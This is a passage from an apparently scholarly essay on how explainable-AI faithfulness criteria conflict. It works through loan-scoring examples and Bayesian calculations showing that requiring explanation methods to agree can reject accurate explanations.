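Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A small loan model shows how this happens for the first two. Suppose the model adds 0.6 to an applicant's score for a guarantor, a house as security, or both, and 0.4 for a steady job. An applicant with all three gets a score of 1. One explanation names the guarantor and another names the job.

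| Explanation | Fall if only the named feature remains | Fall if the named feature is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 0.4 | 0 |
| Job | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The guarantor is the better answer by sufficiency, because it supports more of the score on its own than the job does. By comprehensiveness, the job is better, because the house fully makes up for removing the guarantor. If every explanation method named the job, they would all agree on the better answer by comprehensiveness but the worse one by sufficiency.

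Shanklin and colleagues break each of eight criteria into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In their view, all eight require an explanation to represent the model's behaviour accurately, but this requirement is "incompletely specified". A list of features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and only the explanation's use can settle which is meant.

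Their main example is the notice in which American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, but the official guidance allows different ways of choosing them. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for savings and 12 for employment. If people who barely passed average 12 and 18, the largest shortfall is in employment. If all applicants average 25 and 20, the largest shortfall is in savings. Two methods that used these different averages would disagree, although the guidance permits both.

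Large comparisons suggest that conflicts between criteria are common. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, evaluated 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics and checked whether metrics for the same criterion ranked a method more consistently than random rankings would. For KernelSHAP and two other methods, the metrics did so in a large majority of cases on images. For Gradient × Input, DeepLift and two others, they did so in only about 27 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 10 per cent that would pass the significance threshold by chance. *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, found that two of its faithfulness metrics did not correlate with any of the others.

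A study of whether agreement predicts correctness could reach different conclusions depending on its criterion for correctness. Researchers would have to state what they take an explanation to mean, and choose a criterion that tests it, before counting how often the methods were right.

### When one method is right and the others are wrong

Requiring methods to agree can also lead researchers to reject a correct explanation. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods on XAI-Bench, a collection of artificial datasets introduced in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021). Because the distribution of the data is known, researchers can calculate the exact Shapley values and compare a method's output with them. According to their conference abstract, MAPLE, a relative of LIME, did better than methods based on Shapley values when features were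 strongly correlated. If several Shapley-based methods agreed on such data and MAPLE didn't, a majority vote would favour the less accurate explanation.

Suppose an accurate method names a feature with a probability of 0.95 if the model relies on it and 0.05 if it doesn't, while a weaker method has the earlier rates of 0.8 and 0.3. The accurate method names savings and the weaker one doesn't. If their errors are independent and the prior is 0.5, the probability that the model relies on savings is

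0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.7) ≈ 0.84

The agreement condition would reject this explanation but accept one on which two of the weaker methods agreed, even though the accepted explanation's probability of being correct is only slightly higher, at 0.88. If the two weaker methods shared enough of their mistakes, the accepted explanation would be less likely to be correct than the rejected one.

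Requiring agreement also discards more correct findings as methods are added. If errors are independent, requiring two of the weaker methods to agree keeps 64 per cent of the features that the model uses, and requiring five to agree keeps only 33 per cent.

Schuster and Boge write that explanations failing their criteria "cannot be considered reliable". That is reasonable if nobody knows which method is more accurate, because researchers then can't tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one. It no longer holds once a relevant benchmark has shown one method to be much better than the others. Researchers should then weight each method's result according to its measured error rates.

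The same problem arises when researchers judge a new method by whether it agrees with older ones. If they accept only methods that match the older ones, they will reject any method that corrects a mistake the older ones share. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely et al., 2022) argues against this practice, which it calls "agreement as evaluation" and traces to Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with feature attributions.
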